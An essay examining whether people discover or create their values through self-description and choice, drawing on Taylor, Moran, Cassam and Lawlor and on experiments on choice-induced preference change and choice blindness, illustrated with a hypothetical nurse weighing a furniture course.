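According to Taylor, a subtler emotional vocabulary affects what people feel, and this counts against the view that the man's words merely report a feeling that was already complete. On that view, he had wounded pride all along and had given it the wrong name. In an interview with DeSouza, Taylor credits the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder with seeing that people don't simply have thoughts and feelings and then tell others about them.

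On the opposite model, a feeling is whatever the person thinks it is, so the man's anger was indignation for as long as he called it that and became wounded pride when he changed his mind. But then he would have had no mistake to correct and no reason to be appalled. Taylor thinks each model is partly right. People do become more lucid about themselves, as the first implies, but becoming lucid "changes the object known".

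The anger example works better against the second model than against the first. Taylor says that the anger was *not really* indignation, which implies that the pride was there before the man named it. The new description clearly adds the dismay that follows, but a defender of the detection view can accept this. The dismay could be a reaction to discovering the pride and not part of the pride itself, just as someone's fright at learning she has a fever is not part of the fever.

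Olay (2020), in *Self-interpreting Language Animal*, reports Hartmut Rosa's related criticism that Taylor doesn't make clear whether expressing something reveals it or creates it. Carrigan's post has the same ambiguity. He quotes one of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's clients, who compared working on an idea to watching a photograph appear as it develops. But the exposure fixes what a photograph will show before it is developed, so the comparison suits the detection view better than Taylor's.

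### How a description can be wrong

If a description helps to make its object, it is hard to see how it can be wrong. Suppose that the word "freedom" changes Nadia's feeling in this way:

restlessness + "freedom" → a wish for freedom

If the word has to fit the restlessness she already felt, it reports that feeling, and its influence on her is only a side effect. If it has to fit the wish that results from using it, any word that shapes her wish will fit, and thinking she values something is enough to make it true after all.

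Taylor's account requires the earlier feeling to rule out some descriptions but leave more than one acceptable. He seems to hold this view in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, where he says that an interpretation tries to make sense of something confused. That thing therefore constrains the interpretation, even though it is not yet definite.

Shared language also sets limits. In a passage Olay quotes, Taylor says that people can learn what anger or love is only through experiences they share with others, and that any later innovation has to start from their common language. So Nadia can't make "flight" mean whatever she likes. The word implies that she wants to get away from something, and if nothing about the ward troubles her, it is the wrong word, however compelling she finds it.

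Taylor's remarks suggest several standards for choosing between descriptions that pass this test. Suppose Nadia's restlessness is worst before a shift and disappears on holiday. Suppose also that she doesn't mind the furniture course's fixed hours and strict tutor, and that last winter she turned down a post in an outpatient clinic that would have got her off the ward and spared her night shifts.

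"Flight" seems to fit Nadia's earlier feeling better than "freedom". Someone who wanted freedom would presumably object to a strict tutor too, whereas someone who wanted to get away from the ward would feel worst just before going back to it. But Nadia has to make this comparison from memory, and the word she has since adopted may affect what she remembers. Taylor's angry man may have had an inkling of his motive, but people who accept a new description can easily find inklings of it afterwards. Messages that Nadia sent her sister before anyone suggested either word would be better evidence than her memory.

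She could also ask which description involves less self-deception. For Taylor, error about oneself is a kind of inauthenticity, such as repressing a feeling, as well as a mismatch between words and facts. If Nadia changes the subject whenever anyone mentions a patient who died in March, describing leaving as "freedom" may help her avoid thinking about him. This favours "flight", but the less flattering description is not always the more honest one. A nurse who is afraid to give up her salary might be relieved to hear that leaving would be cowardly. This standard also can't work alone, because we can't identify self-deception without some idea of what the person is hiding from herself.

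Nadia's conduct suggests the opposite. Taylor says that an interpreter should consider a self-interpretation alongside the behaviour around it, much as a historian places a document among the events it relates to. Her refusal of the clinic is hard to explain if she mainly wanted to get off the ward. What she does after adopting a description is weaker evidence because, as Taylor points out, accepting an explanation clearer than her own understanding would change her behaviour. If she decides that she needs freedom and then resigns, her resignation doesn't show that the description was right all along.

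A third description, that Nadia wants work she can finish, may do better than either. On the ward she seldom learns what becomes of her patients, and at the clinic she would have seen each of them for ten minutes, but she repairs a chair from start to finish. This description would explain her dread of going back to the ward, her refusal of the clinic and her indifference to the college's timetable. Someone who believes values are detected will say that she wanted this all along, which is reasonable insofar as it explains what she had already felt and done. But "work whose results I can see" might explain the same facts equally well, and it could lead her to a different life, such as teaching, where she would see results but never really finish. If nothing in her past favours one of these two descriptions over the other, the one she adopts will partly determine what she wants.

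Adopting a description affects how long it lasts, so waiting to see which one lasts is not enough. If she calls her wish a wish for freedom, she will tend to notice restrictions, which will keep the wish alive. If she calls it flight, she may resist the wish out of shame until it fades, and she will then have little left to test the word on. A description gains more support if it survives conditions that should have undermined it, as "freedom" would if it still seemed right after six months with the strict tutor.

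For a similar reason, it is not enough for Nadia's feelings and her description to come to agree. Rosa, in a passage Olay quotes, suggests understanding authenticity as agreement between what a person is like at a more basic level of interpretation and her reflective picture of herself, each of which depends on the other. But a cult could produce this agreement by changing a recruit's feelings until they matched what it told him about himself, so we would still need to know how the agreement came about.

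Even a description that met all these standards would settle only what Nadia cares about, not whether it is worth caring about. Taylor doesn't want his strong evaluations to depend on such descriptions alone. Meijer quotes his warning that moral thinking easily slides into "a celebration of our creative powers", though at its best it tries to overcome subjectivism.

### Whether words cause the change or are part of it

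A sceptic can accept that words change feelings and still say that they only cause the change. If Nadia tells a patient that he looks faint, he may start to feel faint, but her remark is not part of his faintness. Similarly, Nadia might have one definite feeling on Sunday, hear the word "flight", and have another definite feeling on Monday. A good enough psychologist could describe both. Taylor's view would then be a detection view about feelings that change easily.

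Taylor makes the stronger claim that self-understanding partly constitutes what a person feels. His clearest examples of this relation come from social practices. When someone raises her hand at the right moment in a meeting, the rules make her gesture count as a vote, though they don't cause her to vote. Taylor also cites a report that life in traditional Japanese villages rested on consensus and had no place for separate parties bargaining with each other. He argues that the villagers lacked our kind of bargaining itself, not just the vocabulary for it. By contrast, the planets move the same way whether or not people have Newton's mechanics.

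Some feelings seem to include an understanding, even though feelings are not conventions like voting. Indignation, for example, includes seeing someone as having done wrong. If Taylor's angry man no longer thinks the action was wrong, whatever he still feels is not indignation. Taylor makes a similar argument about shame, according to a London Review of Books review of his collected papers. A person can feel ashamed when nothing shameful has happened, but if nothing were ever shameful, no feeling could have the content that makes it shame.

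This only partly supports Taylor's view. Indignation includes a thought about what somebody did, but it doesn't obviously include a thought about itself, such as "this is indignation". A new description of a feeling becomes part of the feeling only if it changes how the person sees her situation. If Nadia accepts that she is running away, she may come to see the course as a hiding place rather than an opportunity, and wanting a hiding place is a different wish. But a new description can also leave the feeling unchanged. Tappolet's zoo visitor can call her fear of the caged tiger groundless and still feel it.

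The reviewer accepts that we can't explain shame as a mere feeling in response to a morally neutral world, but doubts Taylor's further conclusion that no objective account of human beings could succeed. Colour also depends on how things look to us, yet scientists can explain colour vision. A psychologist could likewise treat Nadia's understanding of her wish as one of the facts about it. Taylor's view would then threaten scientific psychology less than he thinks, though the psychologist's own questions might still change what Nadia wants.

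### People who don't put their values into words

Many people seem to have values they never put into words. A joiner might never speak about craft, yet redo a joint inside a drawer where nobody will see it. He clearly values craft no less than someone who talks about it well.

Taylor can reply that articulation takes many forms. In the passage Carrigan quotes, he says that people formulate their desires in images as well as words, and that beings with language can't help articulating them somehow. He also points out that a society can distinguish public from private acts without having words for either, for example if people use a different dialect in each setting. The joiner may similarly distinguish good work from passable work by his tone when he says "that'll do".

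This reply makes the theory less definite. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor leaves articulation "woefully under-articulated". If redoing a joint counts as an articulation, then almost everything people do counts, and Taylor's claim is hard to distinguish from Beauvoir's view that people engrain values by acting on them. If only words count, then the joiner has a value he hasn't articulated, but articulating it might still change it. For example, his daughter might ask whether he would mind if a machine cut joints just as tight as his. He may never have felt anything that settles whether he cares about the joints or about cutting them himself, so in answering he would partly be making up his mind.

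## Knowing one's values by deliberating and by observing oneself

The joiner could answer his daughter's question by deliberating. He would ask whether a machine-cut joint would be any worse and what people would lose if nobody cut joints by hand, and his answer would be a verdict that he now stands behind. He could also answer by observing himself. He might recall that he felt flat for a week after hiring a machine for a rushed order, and treat his feelings and conduct as evidence of an attitude he may already have.

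Deliberating looks like making a value and observing looks like finding one, but neither settles whether he already cared about cutting the joints himself.

### Transparency

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people answer questions about their own beliefs by looking outwards. If someone asks Nadia whether she expects a third world war, she thinks about geopolitics and not about herself. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about herself to a question about the world. If values work the same way, she can make this substitution:

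Do I value craft? → Is craft worth caring about?

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains why the substitution works for belief and extends it to other attitudes. Whether war will come is still a different question from whether Nadia believes it will, since a war might come even if she doesn't expect one. But her belief is up to her, in the sense that it will be whatever she concludes from the evidence about the world. So she can reasonably report her belief by considering only that evidence.

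Moran distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself, which a person answers by discovering a fact, from deliberative questions, which she answers with a decision or commitment. "I don't know how I feel about her" could raise either kind of question. A man might notice something like jealousy whenever he sees a certain woman with other people, and wonder what this feeling is. Or he might know all his reactions to her and still have to settle how to feel. Moran agrees with Taylor that interpreting a feeling can help shape it, but thinks this happens because the person is deliberating about how to feel.

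For belief, the verdict and the attitude match very closely, because to conclude that it is raining is to believe it. Moran doesn't claim that other attitudes always match the verdict so closely. Someone may go on fearing a thing she considers harmless, in which case transparency is an ideal she fails to meet. She must still accept that the question "Is there anything to fear here?" bears on her state, because otherwise that state would not be fear.

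Values seem to fall further short of the ideal than beliefs do. As with Kubala's Icelandic sagas, Nadia judges many more things worth caring about than she actually cares about, so if she inferred her values from those judgments, she would credit herself with too many. She could instead ask whether craft is worth a central place in her life, but then she would have to consider her own history and temperament as well as craft.

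### The gambler's resolution

Moran borrows an example from Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* in which a gambler has sincerely resolved to stop. The gambler thought his resolution put a barrier between himself and gambling, but now he finds that it is only the memory of an idea, and he would have to resolve again.

The gambler can treat his resolve as a psychological fact of a certain strength and use it to predict what he will do, or he can renew it by going back to his reasons for stopping, such as the rent money. Moran argues that predicting can't replace renewing. The gambler's resolve stops being evidence that he will stay away once he no longer endorses it. If he needs the prediction to reassure himself, his endorsement is already weakening, and so is his evidence. Someone predicting another person's actions is not in this position. Moran cites David Hume's prisoner, who finds the gaoler's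 will so fixed that he would rather try to break through the stone and iron of his cell than change the gaoler's mind. The gaoler himself sees keeping the door locked as something he could stop doing at any time.

On Moran's view, the gambler also has to take his record seriously. He would be evading responsibility if he told his wife that his past failures no longer count because he has renounced them, or that his future gambling is an open question on which she knows the odds as well as he does. Suppose Nadia has dropped out of two evening classes. If she tells the college that she values craft, she is committing herself to it, but she is also describing herself, so her record counts against what she says. Yet she could accurately calculate her chance of finishing the course without having decided to finish it.

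### Detecting by looking outwards and making by looking inwards

Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, defends privileged access to our desires without relying on the contrast, suggested by the gambler's case, between deliberation that creates attitudes and observation that records them. On his account, a person detects her desires by looking outward at the things she might want. To find out whether she wants beer or wine, she attends to the drinks themselves. If the wine strikes her as more desirable, she infers that she wants wine, and she may have wanted it before she asked. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, discusses a hungry person who studies a menu to learn what she wants. She might later regret her order, so she can get the answer wrong.

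The inference can fail, since someone lying listlessly on a sofa may judge that a bicycle ride would be desirable without wanting to go on one. Byrne can accept this, because a way of detecting one's desires needn't be infallible. But the person on the sofa would need other evidence, such as how she feels when a friend arrives with the bicycles, to learn that she doesn't want to go.

The philosopher Quassim Cassam also thinks that transparency involves an inference. In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, he says that a person who works out what she believes from what she ought to believe is assuming that her beliefs are as they ought to be. He adds that making something doesn't guarantee knowledge of it. For example, a worker in a souvenir factory who sets out to make miniature Buckingham Palaces with 27 windows may miscount. Nadia could likewise create a value by deliberating and then misdescribe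 it, perhaps by saying she is devoted to craft when she has committed only to making chairs.

Observing oneself can also change what one observes. Moran describes someone who expects to break a resolution and so allows himself a controlled lapse. Each lapse is further evidence that he can't keep his resolutions, which makes his predictions seem more trustworthy than his decisions. A mistaken observation could also produce a value. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer attitudes from their own behaviour. If Nadia had repaired chairs mainly to get away from a noisy flatmate, she might similarly infer from all those weekends that she loved craft, and start to live by that conclusion. Her love of craft would then be new, although she would think she had discovered it.

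A thought can both change a feeling and be evidence of what the feeling is. In Cassam's *Knowing Yourself*, someone concludes that she feels remorse rather than embarrassment because she thinks she did something wrong. Remorse, like indignation, depends on a judgment of wrongdoing, so if she decides that she did nothing wrong, what she feels is no longer remorse. Her new judgment is also her evidence that the feeling has changed.

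### People who need evidence

Cassam (2015) complains that many philosophers write about *homo philosophicus*, an idealised person who has the attitudes they rationally ought to have. Real people have eccentric beliefs, irrational desires and unrealistic hopes. If their attitudes often differ from the ones they ought to have, asking what they ought to care about is a poor way to learn what they do care about.

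Cassam applies this to values in *Knowing Yourself*. The British politician Tony Benn asked in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" Benn might have decided that socialism was correct and still not have known the answer, because having socialist values also involves certain desires and concerns, and a tendency to explain events along socialist lines. He also couldn't have found the answer just by looking at how he lived. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and enjoyed luxury, yet it would be hard to deny that he was a socialist. Cassam concludes that people learn their values mainly by interpreting patterns in their thoughts and desires.

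Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, argues that what to want and what one wants are separate questions. In her example, Katherine wonders whether she wants a second child. She could decide that having one would be good and still not know whether she wants one. So she collects evidence, such as her pleasure in imagining a newborn and something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. But she may then notice that every child she imagines is just like the son she already has, and conclude that she really wants to have him all over again. She probably would not have reached that conclusion by listing the advantages of a second child.

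Katherine can also test whether she wants another child by saying "I think I want another" and keeping the old baby clothes for now. If she is right, the desire should explain why these images keep returning, and she may start to feel anticipation instead of only doubt. Lawlor admits that a sense of ease proves little, because some people cling to any answer that ends the uncertainty. Rehearsing the images might also strengthen the desire, in which case Katherine would be helping to create what she thinks she is observing.

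Cassam discusses a case from Proust in which the narrator, Marcel, deliberates and reaches the wrong conclusion. Marcel compares the mediocre pleasures that Albertine gives him with the richer ones she keeps him from, and concludes that he no longer loves her. Then he hears that she has left, and he is in anguish. Martha Nussbaum thinks that Marcel did not love Albertine while he was denying it, and that his suffering constitutes his love. Cassam replies that people can be jealous or depressed while denying it, and he sees no reason to treat love differently. He regards the anguish as good evidence that Marcel already loved Albertine, but not as proof, because Marcel might have depended on her without loving her.

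### Estrangement

Moran accepts that people sometimes learn their attitudes only from evidence. A psychoanalyst might convince a patient that she feels betrayed by someone from her childhood. But when the patient thinks about that person, she doesn't judge that he betrayed her. She can report the attitude but can't avow it, that is, declare it as her own view of what he did.

Better evidence wouldn't solve this problem. Moran imagines someone who knows all her own attitudes immediately and infallibly, as if by telepathy directed at herself. Even with this ability, the patient could agree with her analyst that nobody had betrayed her and ask what that had to do with her feelings. Moran thinks she would be estranged from her attitude, because her reasons would have no influence on it. Therapy should therefore restore her ability to avow or reject the attitude, as well as inform her that she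 has it.

By this standard, Rafael is estranged from his love of football if he accepts the evidence for it but still considers the sport a waste of time. He could accurately predict which matches he will watch, but he couldn't defend watching them. His estrangement shows that his opinion of football makes no difference to how much he cares about it. It doesn't show that he lacks the value or is unaware of it, since Moran holds that avowal and observation are two ways of knowing the same facts.

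Moran, in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, asks what is wrong with being a spectator of oneself. One problem is that a spectator can learn what she wants without having any view about whether to pursue it. But Lawlor's Katherine need not remain a spectator. Once she has inferred that she wants her son's childhood back, she can ask whether this makes sense as an aim, and her wish may fade when she sees that it doesn't. She is estranged only if she never asks, or if her answer has no effect. Moran's warning therefore applies to people who only observe themselves, and it does little to undermine Lawlor's claim that observation can give ordinary knowledge.

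Corbi (2007) objects that Moran separates the two stances too sharply, and that much of what he describes as an interplay between them takes place within deliberation itself. One of Moran's examples seems to fit this. Someone who can't decide whether to take a job tosses a coin, and it comes up for taking it. She wonders whether she really wants the job and thinks of tossing again to make sure. Another toss couldn't make sure of anything, because the result counts only as long as she lets it. But the first toss may have led her to imagine the job vividly and find that she dislikes the prospect. If Nadia were dismayed when a coin came up for staying on the ward, her dismay would be evidence about her, and whatever caused it might also be a reason against staying.

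### What happened when people analysed their reasons

If thinking about reasons reliably showed people what they cared about, they should be content with the choices they made afterwards. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found cases in which it made people less content. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler 1991) instead compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than the other students did. A second experiment, with 243 students choosing college courses, gave a similar result. But a person can reasonably like a jam that experts dislike, so disagreeing with them is weak evidence of a bad choice.

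Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore asked people later how they felt about their choices. They showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The other 21 wrote about their choice of degree subject and their career plans. All the women rated the posters and were then told, as a surprise, that they could take one home. Each made her choice while the experimenter was out of the room.

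| | Wrote about other matters | Analysed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction (standardised score) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

An experimenter who didn't know which group each woman had been in later telephoned them and reached 40 of the 43. For most of them, the call came an average of 25 days later. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would accept for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, and the difference was statistically significant. On the day they chose their posters, they had rated them as highly as the other women did theirs, so the dissatisfaction seems to have developed afterwards.

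Wilson and colleagues think that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that moved them. In experiments on choice blindness, people even give reasons for choices they never made. The women found about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although the control group hardly ever chose one. Their ratings then closely followed the reasons they had written. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these reasons faded from memory once the poster was on the wall, and the women went back to responding to pictures as they usually did.

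This seems to support the detection view, at least about liking a picture, since the women would have had a stable response that listing reasons hid for a while. But the researchers did not measure what each woman liked before she wrote anything, so they inferred the return to an earlier response from the control group's choices. The women who analysed their reasons and still took an art poster were also somewhat less satisfied than their counterparts in the control group, which the explanation doesn't lead us to expect. Few women chose a humorous poster, so the study can't settle whether those few account for the effect. The study is also small, and much of the earlier work that Wilson and colleagues cite in support comes from Wilson's own group. Only replications by other laboratories could show how far to rely on the result.

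Moran could add that the women were not deliberating in his sense. On the questionnaire, they were explaining reactions they already had, which is a theoretical question, rather than deciding which poster deserved a place on the wall. This is only partly convincing, because about three quarters of their reasons concerned the posters' colours and other contents, which anyone choosing a poster would also consider. A stronger reply is that choosing a poster is a matter of preference, and that a decision about how to live draws on many more considerations than a person can see in a few minutes.

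Wilson and colleagues do not advise people to stop thinking about themselves, and they cite evidence that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way. This favours Katherine's habit of noticing her reactions over a list of pros and cons. More analysis may not help, since in another of their studies people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. The effect in the poster study also seemed concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, although the evidence for that difference was mixed. If the pattern holds beyond posters, Nadia's two years of repairs should make her more likely than a beginner to identify her actual reasons for continuing when she lists what is good about making furniture.

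## Experiments on whether choosing changes what people prefer

Suppose Nadia accepts the college place, and a month later she thinks more highly of furniture-making and less highly of nursing than she did before. Sartre, who thought that deeds form feelings, would say that her choice changed her. But she may have chosen the course because she already cared more about craft than she had realised. Psychologists have tried to tell these explanations apart since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between posters, snacks and household goods.

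*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) describes an experiment with 225 women at the University of Minnesota who thought they were helping with market research. Each woman rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, she could choose between two of them. The experimenter pretended to read the pair off a schedule, but he had picked it from her ratings so that some women faced a close choice and others an easier one. He boxed the article she chose and put it with her belongings, then asked her to rate all eight again.

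Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, so Brehm adjusted for this. After this adjustment, in one group that had faced a close choice, the chosen article's rating rose by an average of 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, so the two moved 0.92 points apart. In the matching group with an easier choice, they moved 0.62 points apart. Women who were given an article without choosing it rated it no higher than before, so owning an article wasn't enough to raise its rating.

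Psychologists call this design the free-choice paradigm, and they call the movement of the ratings the spreading of alternatives. Brehm explained the movement using his supervisor Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to this theory, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with each other or with what they have done. A woman who takes the toaster has accepted its faults and given up the radio's good points. She can reduce her discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. If this explanation is right, her choice has changed how much she likes each item, which psychologists call choice-induced preference change.

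### How ratings can spread when nobody's liking changes

Dozens of studies found the same spread over the next fifty years. In 2010, Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the spread could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Suppose that on a ten-point scale, Nadia's liking for an oak stool is fixed at 6 and her liking for a pine stool is fixed at 4. Her ratings are noisy, so each comes out either one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. An experimenter who wants to give her a hard choice offers her the two stools only if she has rated them equally. That can happen in only one way, when she has rated both of them 5. She picks the oak stool because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the errors are new, so on average she gives oak 6 and pine 4:

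spread = (6 − 5) + (5 − 4) = 2

Nadia's ratings of the stools have moved two points apart, although she likes each stool exactly as much as she always did. Her first ratings happened not to show a difference in how much she liked them, and her choice revealed it.

The result can hold even if she sometimes picks the stool she likes less. If she picks pine, the spread is −2, because the stool she chose falls and the one she rejected rises. If she picks oak nine times out of ten, the average spread is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. If she chooses by tossing a coin, the average spread is zero, because her choice is unrelated to which stool she prefers.

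Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed likings always produce a positive spread if ratings and choices both reflect liking and the ratings do so imperfectly. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi disproved this general claim with a model that meets Chen and Risen's assumptions but can produce a negative spread. They also proved that the claim holds when the two options start with equal ratings, as Nadia's stools did. They agree that the design is flawed, but think that such consistent findings of a positive spread still point to a real effect.

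Brehm's own results are open to the objection. He left out 48 women who had chosen the article they had rated lower, and whose first ratings were the most likely to be misleading. To check that leaving them out didn't explain his main results, he looked at their ratings, which also moved in favour of what they had chosen. But fixed preferences would produce that movement too. His adjustment for extreme ratings doesn't answer the objection either, because it predicted each woman's second rating from her first and ignored what her choice revealed about her preferences.

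Chen and Risen find the same mistake in a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, in which four-year-olds chose between stickers they seemed to like equally. Each child picked one sticker (A) over another (B), and was then offered B or a third sticker (C). Only 37% took B, compared with 53% of children who had received A without choosing it. Slight preferences that the children had all along could explain this result, even if rejecting B didn't make them like it less. Three stickers can be ranked in six orders, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of three: ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes before B in two of these, so we should expect only about a third of the children to take B even if none of their preferences changed.

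### What is left when experimenters remove the artifact

To measure how much of the spread comes from information rather than change, Chen and Risen varied whether people chose before or after their second ranking. Students at the University of Chicago ranked 15 art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, and ranked all 15 again. The other half ranked all 15 again before choosing between those two, so their choice could not affect either ranking. In the first study, students made several choices and knew they would take home only one of the prints they picked. In the second, they expected to receive whichever print they chose from the pair ranked 7th and 9th.

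| Average spread, in places | Chose before ranking again | Chose after ranking again |
|---|---|---|
| First study (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Choosing can't explain the figures in the right-hand column, since those students had not yet chosen. Choosing itself therefore added about half a place in the first study and one place in the second. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second was of borderline statistical significance.

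Another method is to let people believe they are choosing when their choice reveals nothing about their existing preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed up for two milliseconds, but were actually shown a nonsense string of letters. People still liked the destination they believed they had chosen more than they had before the experiment. This did not happen when a computer made the choice.

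Izuma and Murayama also simulated participants whose preferences never changed. The simulation produced a larger spread after hard choices than after easy ones. This is the pattern that dissonance theory predicts, so finding it in real people is not good evidence for the theory. When they pooled four effects from studies that removed the artifact, the average was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of studies that mostly ignored the problem.

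Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs meant to exclude the artifact. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They looked for signs that researchers had published successful experiments and left out failures, and found none. This is good evidence that choosing changes liking, but it isn't conclusive, because the studies averaged only about 51 participants each and tests for missing results can overlook some kinds of bias.

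Economists have asked whether the effect appears when choices have real consequences. *Does choice change preferences?* argues that the psychological evidence can't settle this, partly because the choices were hypothetical, although Brehm's students did expect to keep what they chose. According to a thesis by Brus, Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no consistent change in an experiment with real incentives. Brus then used price promotions to steer people's choices, and found that they came to like the promoted products more as they chose them. Brus says this result needs replicating, and a single thesis can't outweigh the earlier failure to find a consistent change. But the result suggests that whether choosing changes preferences may depend on what people are choosing between.

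More recent research has looked for the effect in long series of food choices rather than in ratings. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* finds that the best way to predict someone's later choices is to assume that each decision raises the value of the food she chooses and lowers the value of the food she rejects.

### Whether people change before or after they choose

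Even if choosing changes liking, Nadia might not have created anything by choosing. According to dissonance theory, she commits herself first and then changes her liking to match. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, propose instead that much of the change happens while she is still deciding. On their account, a person who can't decide between two snacks looks at them more closely and notices things she hadn't considered, such as how dry the biscuit is. Her estimates of the snacks' values become more precise and move apart until she feels confident enough to choose, and her later ratings reflect what she learned.

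In one experiment, researchers asked 123 people in Paris to rate 108 sweet snacks twice and to choose between snacks. Participants also reported how certain they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. One group made its choices between the two rounds of ratings, and the other made them after both. The researchers measured how much the ratings of chosen snacks rose, relative to those of rejected snacks, from the first round to the second. This increase was almost twice as large in the group that chose between rounds (5.0 against 2.6).

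Lee and Daunizeau reasoned that people who are unsure how much they like the snacks have more to learn by thinking, so their ratings should spread further apart, which is what happened. Ratings also spread further when people felt confident in their choice. Lee and Daunizeau argue that, on the dissonance theory, ratings should spread further when people doubt their choice, because they have more discomfort to get rid of.

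The evidence about certainty is weaker than it looks. People who are unsure of their ratings probably give noisier ones, and noise alone can widen the spread. If choosing has an effect beyond noise, the link between certainty and spread should be stronger in the group that chose before rating again, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The corresponding difference for confidence was barely significant. Lee and Daunizeau also say that, as far as they know, nobody had previously derived these predictions from dissonance theory, so its defenders might not accept them.

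Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, looked for the change more directly by having people in two of their three groups rate both snacks on 100-point scales while choosing. The ratings had already spread by 4.0 points in one group and 6.5 in the other, but by the final rating soon afterwards, the spread had shrunk to about 2 points in both. People may exaggerate the difference between two options while deciding, then lose some of that exaggeration once they stop comparing them. Some of the shrinkage could be noise, though. In the group with the larger figure, the ratings counted as the choice, so any accidental gap between them automatically favoured the chosen snack.

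This account can't explain every result, because Sharot's participants chose blind and had nothing to look at more closely. Lee and Daunizeau accept that both processes may operate, but point out that the change after blind choices was small, about 0.07 points compared with 0.38 in an ordinary version of the experiment. They also mention patients with amnesia who showed the usual spread although they couldn't remember choosing. If sound, that finding would count against any theory that people adjust their likings to fit a choice they remember. But Izuma and Murayama point out that the patients took part in the old version of the experiment, where a spread would appear even if their preferences hadn't changed.

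If values change mainly during deliberation, Nadia's week of thinking may have changed hers more than her acceptance letter did. The change would then look more like discovery, since she would have chosen the course after noticing something about it or herself. It could still be creation of the kind Taylor describes, if her thinking made an indefinite liking definite.

### Inferring what one likes from what one does

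Daryl Bem explained Brehm's results by self-perception rather than by discomfort or deliberation. On his theory, people often have only weak or ambiguous inner signs of what they like, so they infer it from their own behaviour, as an observer would. Someone who has never thought about whether she likes brown bread may conclude that she does because she is always eating it. Similarly, one of Brehm's students could notice that she chose the toaster over the radio and infer that she prefers the toaster.

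This inference is often a good one. Chen and Risen's objection assumes that a choice is evidence of what the chooser likes, and the chooser can use that evidence too. If Nadia's first rating of the oak stool was too low, remembering that she chose it could make her second rating more accurate. On Bem's theory, then, some of the change in ratings comes from people recognising a liking they already had. The inference goes wrong when something else caused a person's behaviour and she doesn't realise it, as in the blind choices.

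In 1974 the psychologists Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested whether discomfort plays any part. They asked students to write essays against their own opinions after taking a pill that did nothing. Most experiments of this kind had found that people who feel free to refuse move towards the view they defend. But students who expected the pill to make them tense did not, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. Bem's theory does not predict this. Many psychologists have since used dissonance to explain cases where people act against a clear attitude, and self-perception to explain cases where their attitude is vague.

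That division of labour now looks less secure. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* discusses a recent failed attempt by Vaidis and colleagues to repeat the essay-writing effect, and suggests that the laboratory settings or changes over time might be responsible. Until someone establishes which, the essay experiments are poor evidence for any theory about why choosing changes liking.

*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk, and finds that they too came to like an option less after not choosing it. The experiments ruled out a simple attraction to novelty and existing attitudes towards the options as explanations. Infants have no well-developed idea of themselves, so they are unlikely to reason that they must like what they picked, or to worry about looking foolish. Adults may do both, but at least part of the effect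 seems to occur without either.

### Defending choices one never made

If people infer what they like from what they choose, someone who is mistaken about her choice should come to like the thing she thinks she chose. The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, at Lund University in Sweden, found a way to create such mistakes. In an experiment their group published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that the face they had picked didn't have. The researchers call this choice blindness.

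In a later experiment, people saw the same pairs of faces a second time. They now more often chose the faces they had originally rejected, and rated those faces as more attractive when they saw each one separately. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here because a person's real choice showed that she preferred the other face. Fixed preferences would therefore have moved her ratings in the opposite direction.

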